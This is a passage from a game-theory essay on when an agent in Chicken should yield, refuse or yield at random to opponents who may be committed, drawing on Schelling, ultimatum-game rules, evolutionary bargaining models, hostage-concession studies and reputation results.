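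### When exploitability would be a reason to refuse

One could still hold that an agent should never adopt an exploitable policy, even if it has the higher expected payoff. Macé and colleagues consider a similar rule for agents that become aware of new possibilities, and reject it because it "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". In the game with a predictor, the rule would require the agent to refuse at every p. Compared with yielding, this would lower its expected payoff per encounter by 2 at p = 0.3 and by 8 at p = 0.9. The agent would accept these losses to deny responsive opponents a win, even though its own payoffs already include everything it loses when they win.

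The rule is easier to defend if refusing changes the opponents agents meet later. Blind committers don't look at which agent they are facing, so one agent's policy can't affect them, but the habits of agents like it can. Suppose 25 of the 30 opponents who would dare against any individual agent are blind committers who would stop if agents of its kind became known for refusing. Once they had stopped, an agent would lose 50 points per 100 encounters by refusing and still lose 100 by yielding. Before that, the agents would lose 300 points per 100 encounters in the crashes that taught blind committers to stop. They would also all have to refuse, even though each could avoid the crashes by yielding and still benefit from the others' reputation.

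## Yielding only part of the time

When the opponent dares, the agent can yield with some probability s instead of always yielding or always refusing. It can set s so that a responsive opponent expects to lose by daring. The idea comes from a different bargaining game, where it is easier to follow.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A proposer who knows that the responder will accept any split will offer very little. But a responder who rejects every unequal split gets nothing when the proposer offers one, perhaps because the two honestly disagree about what is fair.

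In *planecrash*, a serial novel by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, children learn a rule that avoids both problems. They have 12 sweets to divide, so the fair split is 6:6. If the proposer asks for 7 and offers 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, which is less than the fair split would give. The responder still expects almost 5 × 6/7, or about 4.3. If the proposer asks for 8, the responder accepts with a probability a little further below 6/8, so a bigger demand always does worse than a smaller one.

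Mikhail Samin, who extended Yudkowsky's rule to threats, points out that it accepts unfair offers as often as a responder can without rewarding the people who make them. Other rules also remove the reward but reject more offers. One reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. With $10 to split, that rule accepts an offer of $4 only 40% of the time, while Yudkowsky's accepts it about 83% of the time.

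People in experiments reject low offers more often than the rule requires. According to *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page, subjects accepted offers of $4, $3 and $1 out of $10 in 79%, 45% and 20% of cases, below the rule's limits of 83%, 71% and 56%. A proposer therefore expects slightly less from offering $4 (6 × 0.79 = $4.74) than from an even split, which subjects accepted 96% of the time (5 × 0.96 = $4.80). But subjects with high scores on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so a proposer facing them would gain by offering it. Subjects needn't have randomised to produce these rates. Each may have had a fixed minimum, and a proposer who can't tell them apart faces the same odds either way.

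### The same rule in Chicken

Suppose the agent dares if the opponent swerves, and yields with probability s if the opponent dares. Daring gives a responsive opponent 0 with probability s and −10 otherwise, an average of −10(1 − s). Swerving gives it −1. It therefore dares only if

−10(1 − s) > −1, which means s > 0.9.

If the agent yields just under 90% of the time, responsive opponents swerve and the agent gets 0 against them. Against a committed opponent it gets 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9. Its expected payoff is therefore −1.9p, ignoring the small margin below 0.9. This is better than the refuser's −10p whenever there are any committed opponents, and better than the yielder's −1 when p is below 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

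| p | Always refuse | Yield just under 90% of the time | Always yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.095 | −1 |
| 0.3 | −3.00 | −0.57 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −5.00 | −0.95 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −8.00 | −1.52 | −1 |

Over 100 encounters at p = 0.3, the randomising agent meets 30 committed opponents, yields to 27 of them and crashes into 3, for a total of −57 points. It passes the loss, incentive and expected-utility tests, while neither of the simpler policies can pass all three at that p. It also has less need to tell the two types of opponent apart. An agent that recognised committed opponents perfectly would lose 30 points, so this ability would save a randomiser at most 27 points, compared with 70 for a yielder.

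No other value of s is worth considering. At p = 0.3, the expected payoff rises from −3 at s = 0 to −0.84 at s = 0.8 and −0.60 at s = 0.89. Just above 0.9 it drops to about −1.9, because every responsive opponent now dares, then rises to −1 at s = 1. An agent that yields 95% of the time has the drawbacks of both policies, since its opponents all dare and it still crashes into one in twenty of them.

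Schelling (1980, first published 1960) works through an equivalent calculation for a "fractional threat" in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The opponent gets 1 for getting its way, 0 for complying and −X in the mutual disaster. The threatener gets 1 if the opponent complies, 0 if it gives way itself and −Y in the disaster. If the threatener carries out the threat with probability π, the opponent complies only when π is above 1/(1 + X). If P is the probability that the threat fails regardless of π, the threatener expects 1 − P − PπY. The payoffs used here correspond to X = Y = 9, because a crash is 9 points worse than yielding and yielding is 1 point worse than winning. The threshold for π is then 1/10, where the threatener expects 1 − 1.9P. Subtracting 1 to return to the original scale gives −1.9P.

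In his own example of Chicken, Samin aims for a fair result rather than outright victory. Winning is worth 5, yielding −1 and a crash −100, and he treats a coin toss over who yields, worth 2 to each player, as fair. If an agent yields to 97% of dares, an opponent who dares expects 1.85 and would do better to accept the toss. With the payoffs used here, the toss is worth −0.5 to each player, and the agent could yield to just under 95% of dares. If responsive opponents accept the toss, the agent expects −0.5 − 0.95p. This is exactly halfway between −1.9p and −1, so it is never better than both. But the agent crashes into half as many committed opponents as it would under the policy worth −1.9p, and aiming for the toss may suit an agent that doubts whether opponents will accept losing every time.

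### When the opponent has less to lose

The limit of 0.9 depends on the opponent's payoffs, which the agent may not know. Suppose a crash gives the opponent −5 instead of −10. Against an agent that yields 90% of the time, the opponent then gets −0.5 by daring and −1 by swerving. All responsive opponents therefore dare, and the agent averages −1.9 whatever p is, which is worse than if it always yielded.

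An opponent whose crash payoff is −5 dares if s is above 0.8. To deter an opponent whose crash payoff is −c, the agent must refuse to yield with a probability slightly above 1/c. The next table shows the consequences for an agent whose own crash payoff is still −10.

| Opponent's crash cost (c) | Yield less often than | Agent's payoff against a committed opponent | Better than always yielding if p is below |
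|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −5.50 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 80% | −2.80 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 90% | −1.90 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 95% | −1.45 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 99% | −1.09 | 0.92 |

Randomising lowers the agent's payoff only slightly when opponents have a great deal to lose. If they have little to lose, the agent has to refuse so often that it does nearly as badly as it would by always refusing.

An agent that is unsure about c should usually yield somewhat less often than its best estimate of c allows. At p = 0.3, yielding 85% of the time instead of 90% lowers the agent's payoff by 0.135 per encounter, but yielding slightly too often lowers it by 1.33. Suppose some responsive opponents lose 5 in a crash and the others lose 10. At p = 0.3, the agent should yield only 80% of the time if more than about a fifth of the responsive opponents lose 5. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs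 never to give in. Opponents then gain nothing by making threats, but the agent again bears the full loss from refusing.

Schelling saw that the simple calculation works only if opponents fall into two distinct groups, with none in between. He compares this to dividing burglars into those who steal for money, whom a given risk of punishment certainly deters, and those who steal for fun, whom no available punishment deters. If opponents instead vary smoothly in how much they want to avoid a crash, each reduction in s, the probability of yielding, deters a few more of them, and the agent has to weigh that benefit against the extra crashes with committed opponents.

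Misreadings hurt a randomiser much less than a refuser. If p = 0.05 and 5% of responsive opponents dare by mistake, a randomiser gets about −0.19, while a refuser gets about −0.98, hardly better than always yielding. However, opponents must read a randomiser more precisely, because their choice depends on whether s is, for example, 0.89 or 0.91. That difference is harder to detect than the difference between an agent that always dares and one that always swerves.

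### When the opponent can foresee the draw

The rule assumes that the opponent can predict the agent's odds but not the result of the draw. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) illustrate this distinction in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* with a robot that uses a random number generator to choose its moves in rock–paper–scissors. A player who learns only the robot's odds gains nothing, but one who can also predict the generator wins every time.

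In Chicken, an opponent who foresees the result of the agent's random draw dares when the agent will yield and swerves when it will refuse. An agent that yields 90% of the time then gets −0.9 against responsive opponents instead of 0. Its overall payoff is −0.9 − p, a weighted average of the payoffs from always yielding and always refusing, so randomising can no longer beat the better of the two. At p = 0.3, the agent gets −1.2, compared with −1 from always yielding.

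If only some responsive opponents can foresee the draw, the policy may still beat always yielding. At p = 0.3, it does so as long as fewer than about 68% of them can foresee it. The agent can also protect itself by drawing from a physical source of randomness after the opponent has moved. If a program uses an ordinary pseudorandom generator, anyone who can read both its code and its seed (the number the generator starts from) could predict the draw.

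Another defence is to avoid randomising. Schelling remarks that randomising is a way to shrink a threat that is too big and can't be divided. Suppose the agent could yield every time, but in a way that lowered the opponent's payoff by just over 1 point and its own by an extra 0.9. Its average results would be the same as the randomiser's, and the opponent would have no random outcome to predict.

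Predicting the agent may also take the opponent time or effort. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, if one player can learn the other's odds by giving up some payoff, this does not help in games where the second player sees the first one's move before acting. Chicken with a predictor has that structure, and their reasoning carries over. Suppose an opponent would dare if it learned nothing about the agent. If the agent's s is 0.89, the opponent would expect −1.1 from daring and gets −1 by swerving, so learning s gains it only 0.1, and it won't look if looking lowers its payoff by more than that. At s = 0.8, looking would gain it a full point. But once it has looked, it will swerve at 0.89 as readily as at 0.8, so the agent is tempted to raise s again, and an opponent who expects this won't look in the first place. The rule works best when the opponent can read the agent without lowering its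 own payoff, or when something prevents the agent from raising s to the limit.

### Carrying out the refusal

The agent draws "refuse" one time in ten. Like any other refuser, it would then do better by swerving, so it may want to draw again. If it allows itself one redraw, the chance of refusal falls from 10% to 1%. An opponent who anticipates the redraw expects only −0.1 from daring, so it dares.

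Past behaviour is weak evidence that the agent will refuse to yield when its randomisation calls for it. An agent that really does yield with probability s = 0.9 will yield ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and an observer of those ten encounters couldn't distinguish it from an agent that always yields.

Schelling suggests taking the final decision partly out of the threatener's hands. A driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun can speed up until there is a real risk of a fatal accident, and keep going until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver never has to decide to crash, but can make the threat only by starting to run the risk, and the crash may come before the hitchhiker has had time to comply. Schelling assumes that the risk of such an accident is proportional to π, which gives smaller threats a further advantage. If a device that always responds to a dare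 with a crash also goes off by mistake against 5% of opponents who swerve, the agent loses an average of 0.5 points per opponent who swerves. With a device that responds to only one dare in ten, the agent would lose 0.05.

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* applies the same idea to nuclear weapons. A state whose existence isn't at stake would never deliberately launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that could strike back, because that would be close to suicide. The article argues that the danger of a conventional war escalating by accident keeps the peace. On this account the threat is credible because neither government fully controls the outcome. The risk of accidental war is also hard to adjust, so a government can't set it at slightly over one in ten, as the rule for Chicken would require.

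In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee reports using the rule on their boss. Before a performance review, the employee told the boss their chances of staying: 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if placed on a formal improvement plan. The employee got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to fix the result in advance with a hashed seed, a scrambled version of the starting number that the boss could later check against the original, but the boss didn't think it was necessary.

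The case is weak evidence that the rule works. The die never required the employee to leave, so nobody found out whether they would have gone. It isn't clear that the schedule affected the rating. It also isn't clear how badly losing the employee would have hurt the boss, so one can't tell whether a 10% chance of departure was enough. The employee worked in financial risk analysis, where people are used to thinking in probabilities, and a commenter warned that in most workplaces the same move would permanently damage trust.

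### Opponents who decide without looking

Even an agent that credibly randomises can influence only opponents who take its policy into account. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes this objection to proposals for rejecting unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. An agent that follows such a rule deliberately avoids basing its policy on the opponent's, so that the opponent can't exploit it. The opponent may reason the same way and lock in a large demand, expecting many agents to give way to demands they can't change. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines an opponent who replies that it chose its offer before it knew whom it would face, and that it hopes the random draw goes in its favour.

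The agent should include these blind committers in p. If 20 opponents in 100 are committed for reasons of their own and another 40 have locked in without looking, p is 0.6. The randomiser then gets −1.14 and would do better by always yielding. Samin calls an opponent a "stone" if its behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the agent's response. He would follow the rule even against stones, because he expects agents who do so to have fewer stones thrown at them. That may be true of stones thrown on purpose, but it doesn't help with opponents who would have been there anyway. When p is above 0.53, the rule loses more points to those opponents than it recovers from the others.

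In a discussion under Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a commenter considered the same problem for programs that can read each other's code. The commenter proposed that Alice's program should first try to agree on a joint plan with Bob's, such as a coin toss over who swerves. If it finds that Bob's program has already committed to going straight, it should go straight often enough to make Bob regret not coordinating, by keeping his expected payoff slightly below what he would have got from the result Alice considers fair. Within that limit, it should do as well for Alice as possible. The commenter argued that if Alice's program always swerved in this situation, Bob's best choice would be a program that always goes straight and makes this as obvious as it can.

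Soto shared the intuition but asked why Alice would want to go straight after learning that Bob will. Soto thought that she would mainly have to care, for its own sake, about fairness or about what would have happened in other circumstances. Soto also asked why Bob should respond to the threat of regret by coordinating, since he might instead escalate by punishing programs whose idea of fairness is too far from his own. Soto concluded that the answer depends on one's prior about the other players.

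An updateless agent can answer the first doubt without caring about fairness, because when p is below 0.53, occasionally going straight is the best policy according to its prior.

The second doubt is harder to answer, but we can work out how common Bob's kind of escalation would have to be to make always yielding better. Suppose p = 0.3, and some of the 70 responsive opponents in every 100 dare against any agent that ever refuses, to punish it. The randomiser gets −1.9 against each of these punishers, as it does against committed opponents, while a yielder gets −1 against everyone. With 10 punishers among the 70, the randomiser averages −0.76 and still does better than the yielder. With 23 or more, always yielding is better.

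## Estimating how many opponents are committed

Every threshold above depends on p. To estimate p, an agent has to work out how many of the opponents who dared would have done so anyway, so counting dares isn't enough.

### Sorting the opponents who dare

Opponents fall into three types. A responsive opponent would have swerved if it had known that this agent refuses to yield. A blind committer would have dared even then, but would not have locked in daring if agents of this kind usually refused. A committed opponent would have dared in both cases, and only opponents of this type count towards p.

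Both questions concern things that didn't happen, so the agent needs comparisons. To answer the first, it can check whether the opponent could have learned the agent's policy before choosing, and how similar opponents behave towards agents known for refusing. To answer the second, it can compare places or periods where agents like it mostly yielded with those where they mostly refused.

Suppose 100 opponents dare against an agent that always yields. Of these, 45 knew its policy, and past encounters suggest that 40 of them are responsive, meaning they would swerve for a known refuser. The other 5 are committed and would dare anyway. The remaining 55 opponents locked in without looking. In a similar population where agents of this kind usually refuse, only 10 opponents lock in. This implies that 10 of the 55 are also committed, and that the other 45 are blind committers, who would not have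 locked in if such agents usually refused. The share of committed opponents, p, is therefore 0.15, and the share of blind committers, b, is 0.45.

A blind committer can't read an individual agent's odds of yielding, so it responds to the average across agents of this kind. It gains from locking in as long as they yield to more than 90% of dares, the same threshold as for an opponent who can read a single agent's odds. In a population of 1,000 agents, one that switches from yielding to refusing lowers that percentage by only 0.1 points.

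An agent that decides only for itself must therefore compare p + b with its thresholds. In the example, p + b is 0.6, which is above 0.53, so it should always yield. The result changes if one decision binds every agent of the kind, as when a government sets a rule for all its negotiators. If they all yield just under 90% of the time, and this becomes known, blind committers stop locking in. Only a share p = 0.15 of opponents is then still committed, and each agent averages about −0.29.

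The agent's estimate of p should exclude responsive opponents who have misread the agent. The agent should account for them in the accuracy of prediction instead, because a policy that is easier to read would reduce their number but not the number of committed opponents.

### How stubborn opponents arise and persist

Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent could set its prior by considering the processes, such as evolution, that might have shaped its opponents, and the mix of strategies each process would produce. Economic models of bargaining often skip this step and instead assume a share of stubborn bargainers, then derive what follows from it. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), for example, adds "irrational types" who never change their demands, a simplification that keeps the mathematics manageable.

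Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, asks which bargainers would survive if successful strategies spread. His players divide a pie and may recognise each other's strategies. "Obstinate" players make the same demand whoever they face, and "sophisticated" ones adapt to what they expect the other to do. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate players who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. For example, a player who insists on 60% gets it from anyone flexible but nothing from someone who insists on half, while a player who insists on half gets half from both. In sufficiently noisy environments, sophisticated players survive as well.

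Stubborn opponents count towards p only if they would dare against a refuser whatever else they were offered. An opponent who insists on an equal split might accept a coin toss over who swerves, which gives each side −0.5 on average. Anyone who would accept that doesn't belong in p.

A similar calculation for Chicken gives an actual number. Suppose a share x of the population is obstinate and always dares. The rest are responsive. They always yield to obstinate players, and when two of them meet, each wins half the time, so they average −1/2 against each other. An obstinate player gets 0 against responsive players and −10 against other obstinate ones, an average of −10x. A responsive player averages −x − (1 − x)/2. Whichever kind does better becomes more common, until the two averages are equal:

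10x = x + (1 − x)/2, so x = 1/19.

This equals the rate of daring in the random equilibrium of ordinary Chicken with ε = 1/2, because the payoffs are the same. Two responsive players average −1/2, as two swerving players do in that game.

The obstinate share is 1/19, but it would have to reach 1/10 for always yielding to be better than refusing. More generally, if a crash gives −C, the obstinate share settles at 1/(2C − 1), which is below the threshold of 1/C whenever C is above 1. An agent that finds a larger share of committed opponents than its threshold therefore needs another explanation for them, such as that they mind a crash less than it does or bound themselves for reasons outside the game.

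The obstinate share also depends on how readily the others yield. If responsive players yield to obstinate ones with probability s, a single obstinate newcomer gets −10(1 − s), while the responsive majority gets −1/2. If s is below 0.95, the newcomer does worse than the majority, and an established obstinate group of any size also shrinks.

| How often responsive players yield to obstinate ones | Share of obstinate players in the long run |
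|---|---|
| 100% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 4.3% |
| 97% | 2.2% |
| 96% | 1.1% |
| 95% or less | 0 |

The limit is 95% here, rather than the 90% that deters an individual opponent, because an obstinate player who became responsive would get −1/2, while an opponent who swerves for a daring agent gets −1.

A single agent can't make an obstinate player swerve, but obstinate players eventually become less common if the population yields less often. In the long run, they therefore behave like blind committers, even though they never calculated that daring would be worthwhile. An agent that decides for its whole kind should leave them out of p, provided it can wait for their numbers to fall.

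Players who drive out obstinate opponents by sometimes refusing to yield do worse than those who always yield, though everyone benefits as obstinate players disappear. When the obstinate share is 1/19, a responsive player who yields 94% of the time does about 0.03 worse per encounter than one who always yields. Once the obstinate players have gone, nobody tests whether the others would refuse, so players can drift back to always yielding, and obstinate players can then return.

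Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, give another reason to expect stubborn players to persist. They assume that more sophisticated behaviour lowers a rational player's payoff. However small the reduction, a population is evolutionarily stable only if it also contains "behavioural" players, their term for those who aren't fully rational. Suppose responsive players in the Chicken population have driven out obstinate ones but still lose a little in each encounter by checking whom they face. Players who skipped the check would do equally well without that loss, so they would spread, and obstinate players would then have more opponents to exploit.

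This argument implies that p + b is unlikely to be exactly zero, but it doesn't provide an estimate of its size. Outcomes don't reveal it either. The stable states that Abreu and Sethi find range from immediate agreement to bargaining that wastes the entire surplus, and behavioural players are most common near both extremes, so a population with hardly any breakdowns may still contain many behavioural players. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, lets stubborn bargainers choose their opening demand and finds that, when they are rare, either type could end up with any feasible payoff, so payoffs alone would not show how many bargainers were stubborn.

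### Evidence from hostage-taking

Governments deciding whether to make concessions to kidnappers face a version of the agent's problem, and researchers have records of the outcomes. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compare three groups of countries that made concessions at different rates. Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events whose rate can shift at unknown dates. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

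These figures give a rough estimate of how many kidnappings would have happened without concessions. If concessions raise the number from 100 to 187, then 87 of the 187, or 47%, depended on concessions, and 53% would have happened anyway. With the lowest estimate, a 26% increase, that share is about 79%. So even under the largest estimate, most of the kidnappings that a conceding country suffers would still happen if it refused.

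That doesn't mean that most of the kidnappers are committed. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, gives several reasons why kidnappers might ignore a policy of refusal, and they fall into all three kinds:

- Some want publicity, a shield against bombing or an excuse to kill a hostage. They get this even if the government refuses, so they are committed.
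- Some seize whoever is at hand, and criminal gangs may sell captives to terrorist groups. If they count on somebody paying, without knowing which government or family it will be, they are blind committers.
- Some don't know about the US policy or don't believe it. They are responsive kidnappers who have misread the agent, and they have had some excuse. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon.

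Nobody has sorted the recorded cases this way, and it would be hard to do. Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database, and the perpetrators are unknown in 118 of them. Liu and Eisner (2024) note in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* that much remains unknown about why violent political groups take up kidnapping.

Jenkins also doubts that refusing deters kidnappers at all. In the same database, Americans and Britons, whose governments have the clearest policies of refusal, are the most frequent victims, with 356 and 149 cases. French and German citizens, whose governments reportedly pay, account for 143 and 108. This is weak evidence, as Jenkins acknowledges, because the counts don't allow for how many citizens of each country were in dangerous places. He also describes two studies that disagree with Brandt and colleagues. Loertscher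 and Milton (2015) examined kidnappings by jihadist groups and found little sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017) looked at 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken.

The studies could disagree partly because they address different questions. The US policy worked if more Americans would have been kidnapped without it, even if at least as many Americans as French citizens were kidnapped. Brandt and colleagues claim that more would have been, but they have to infer how many from a model, and they have little data. The database records an average of about eight kidnappings of Americans a year, with a range of 1 to 19.

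The policies they compare also differ less than their labels suggest. According to Jenkins's summary of their data, kidnappers obtained concessions in about 11% of American and 10% of British cases in 2001–2013, and in about 24% of cases involving the ten countries with a reputation for conceding. None of these countries came close to always yielding, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen to a country that did. Kidnapping also continued despite frequent refusal. A kidnapper who is refused may lose very little, whereas a driver in Chicken would never dare against an agent that refused three times in four.

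The evidence from individual countries is also mixed. Brazil released 15 prisoners in return for the US ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. These concessions seem to have invited larger demands. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to negotiate. In Argentina, where the government also took a hard line, guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal seems to have shifted the threats to targets more willing to pay. Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the suppression of the groups responsible. He cautiously concludes that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is better than the evidence that refusing them deters it.

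The harm from refusing is easier to see. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. Suppose that policy alone explained this difference and that concessions would raise kidnappings by 87%, the estimate for the United States and Britain. For every 100 Americans taken under a policy of refusal, 47 would die. Under a policy of concessions, kidnappers would take 187 and kill about 22. The true difference is probably smaller, because these groups were especially hostile to the United States and the calculation omits people killed with weapons bought with ransoms. But it does show that a policy can attract many more threats and still result in fewer hostage deaths. Similarly, yielding in Chicken can be the better policy when p is high, even if it attracts more challengers.

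### Choosing without a trusted prior

These sources don't supply a value of p that an agent could adopt, but often it doesn't need a precise one. If responsive opponents can tell how likely the agent is to yield, and lose as much in a crash as it does, yielding just under 90% of the time is the best policy whenever p + b is below about 0.53. The agent only has to judge whether p + b is above or below that figure, and it loses little if it misjudges a value close to it. For example, if p + b is really 0.6, an agent that yields just under 90% of the time loses 0.14 per encounter compared with always yielding.

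One way to fill the gap is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility one can't tell apart. Macé and colleagues use it in an example they admit is unrealistic, giving each of their two types a probability of 1/2. At p = 1/2, randomising is slightly better than always yielding (−0.95 against −1). But if the agent lists blind committers as a separate type, each of the three types gets 1/3, so p + b is 2/3 and always yielding is better (−1 against about −1.27). The principle is a poor basis for the choice because the better option changes even though the agent has learned nothing about its opponents.

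Other rules don't use probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the agent chooses the policy whose lowest possible payoff is highest. Under minimax regret, it chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much less the agent gets than if it had known the opponent's type and chosen the best policy for it. That best policy yields 0 against a responsive opponent and −1 against a committed one.

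| Policy | Against responsive | Against committed | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | −10 | −10 | 9 |
| Yield just under 90% of the time | 0 | −1.9 | −1.9 | about 0.9 |
| Always yield | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The worst-case rule recommends always yielding, because the agent then never gets less than −1. It would recommend this even if the agent knew that only one opponent in a million was committed. Every responsive opponent who knew that the agent followed the rule could safely dare. Minimax regret recommends yielding just under 90% of the time. If the agent yields less often than that, its regret against committed opponents grows. If it yields 90% of the time or more but not always, responsive opponents dare and it still sometimes crashes into them, so its regret is above 1.

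Minimax regret is the more sensible rule here because it takes both kinds of error into account, but it favours randomising over always yielding by a margin of only 0.1. If a crash gives responsive opponents −5 instead of −10, the agent has to refuse slightly more than one dare in five to deter them. This raises its regret against committed opponents to 1.8, so always yielding becomes the better policy by this rule too. The two policies have the same maximum regret when the opponent's crash payoff is −9. An agent too uncertain to estimate p may well be unsure of its opponents' payoffs too, and then minimax regret gives it little reason to randomise.

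Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, finds a more useful guarantee for a related problem. Two players bargain over a surplus that loses value with delay. One of them, here called Ann, announces a schedule of demands and then becomes committed to it with probability z. She knows nothing about what her opponent believes or plans, except that he is rational and thinks there is at least a probability z that she will stick to her schedule. The largest share she can be sure of is

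1/(1 − ln z),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 30% of the surplus if z is 1 in 10, 13% if it is 1 in 1,000 and 7% if it is 1 in a million. Even a tiny chance of being committed is therefore worth a good deal.

To get this share, Ann should demand it at the start, then raise her demand just fast enough to make up for the delay. If her opening demand is u and the surplus loses value at rate r, she demands ue^(rt) at time t until she is demanding everything. A low demand is tempting to accept, so her opponent will hold out only if he thinks she is likely to give in soon. If she doesn't, he quickly becomes convinced that she is committed.

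He holds out longest if he believes that she gives in at the rate that makes him indifferent between waiting and accepting, r/(ue^(rt)). Integrated until her demand reaches the whole surplus, this rate gives (1 − u)/u. He becomes certain that she is committed once the integral reaches ln(1/z). To be sure that he accepts in time, she therefore needs (1 − u)/u > ln(1/z), or u < 1/(1 − ln z). If she could announce only a fixed demand, she could guarantee less, by a factor of up to about 2.7 when z is small.

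Wolitzky also considers the case in which the opponent may be committed too. Ann's guarantee is then multiplied by the probability that he isn't, because she can't guarantee herself anything against a committed opponent, who might demand the whole surplus. If z is 1 in 10 and he is committed with probability 0.3, she can be sure of 0.7 × 30%, or about 21%. So Ann doesn't need to know what an uncommitted opponent believes, but her guarantee is still small if p is high.

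However, the bargainer's best schedule is the same whatever the probability p that her opponent is committed, so she can choose it without estimating p. This is because she gets nothing from an opponent committed to taking everything, whether she gives in or holds out. An agent in Chicken has to estimate p, because it loses 9 points more by refusing a committed opponent than by yielding.

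## Using behaviour over time: reputation, imitation and waiting

Over a series of encounters, an opponent who can't predict the agent's policy can still look at how the agent treated earlier opponents. This gives even an agent that always updates a reason to crash, because a crash today may make later opponents swerve. Opponents have the same reason to crash, so some of those who look committed are only building a reputation.

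### Why a small doubt makes ordinary players fight

The standard example is a chain store that faces possible rivals one after another. Wolitzky (2024) gives the payoffs in a set of lecture slides, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. If a rival stays out, it gets 0 and the store gets *a*, which is more than 1. If the rival enters and the store fights, each gets −1. If the rival enters and the store accommodates it, the store gets 0 and the rival makes a profit.

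Suppose everyone knows that the store cares only about its total payoff. It will accommodate the last rival, because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the second-to-last rival can't change that, so the store accommodates that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier rival. Economists call this the chain store paradox, because a rival should, by this argument, expect the store to accommodate it even after the store has fought 100 others.

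Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, resolved the paradox in 1982 by adding a small probability that the store is a "tough type" that always fights. Rivals can then no longer count on an ordinary store to accommodate the first of them, because if they did, a single fight would convince all later rivals that the store was tough, and an ordinary store would do better to fight. In equilibrium, rivals stay out until the series is nearly over. The length of the final phase, when rivals may enter, depends on how likely they thought a tough store was at the start, but not on the number of rivals. With enough rivals, the store's average payoff is therefore close to a.

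An agent that plays Chicken against a series of opponents is in the store's position if each opponent moves first and knows how the agent responded to earlier dares. Deterring one rival is enough to make up for the store's loss from a fight. In Chicken, the agent scores 9 points less by crashing than by yielding, and it gains only 1 point for each opponent it deters. An uncommitted agent therefore has no reason to crash unless it can deter more than nine later opponents.

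### How many crashes a reputation takes

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a more general result. They consider a long-lived player and the strategy it would most like to commit to. If there is any positive probability that the player will always follow that strategy, its payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a certain bound. As the player becomes more patient, the bound approaches what it would get if it were committed.

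The proof, which Wolitzky sets out in the same lecture, counts how often opponents can be surprised. Let z be the probability that opponents give to the agent being committed to refusing. As before, an opponent dares only if it thinks the chance of a crash is 0.1 or less. If the agent does crash, Bayes' rule gives

new z = z / P(crash),

since a committed agent was certain to crash. P(crash) is at most 0.1, so each crash multiplies z by at least ten. If z starts at 0.01, one crash raises it to at least 0.1 and another raises it to 1. It can't go any higher, so the agent needs at most two crashes before every responsive opponent swerves. In general, the limit is ln z / ln 0.1, rounded down.

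Two crashes give the agent −20, and it then gets 0 in every later encounter. An agent that always yields gets −1 each time, so refusing is better if there are more than 20 encounters.

| Initial probability that the agent is committed (z) | Most crashes needed | Refusing is better after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 encounters |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 20 encounters |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 30 encounters |
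| 1 in a million | 6 | 60 encounters |

The agent takes losses early to build a reputation and benefits later, so it needs some patience. If each encounter counts δ times as much as the one before and z is 0.01, the version of the bound in Manea's *Reputation* (2016) guarantees the agent an average payoff of at least −10(1 − δ²), which is better than −1 if δ is above about 0.95. An agent with a 5% chance that each encounter is the last is right at this threshold and can expect about 20 encounters in all.

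For a reputation to work, opponents only need to expect the agent to refuse, whether or not they think it is committed. An ordinary agent that has crashed twice to protect its later payoffs may well refuse again. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modification when players move in turn, because observers then can't tell some strategies apart. For example, if an opponent swerves, nobody learns how the agent would have answered a dare. This does no harm in Chicken, because an opponent who swerves has already given the agent the result it wanted.

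### When building a reputation doesn't pay

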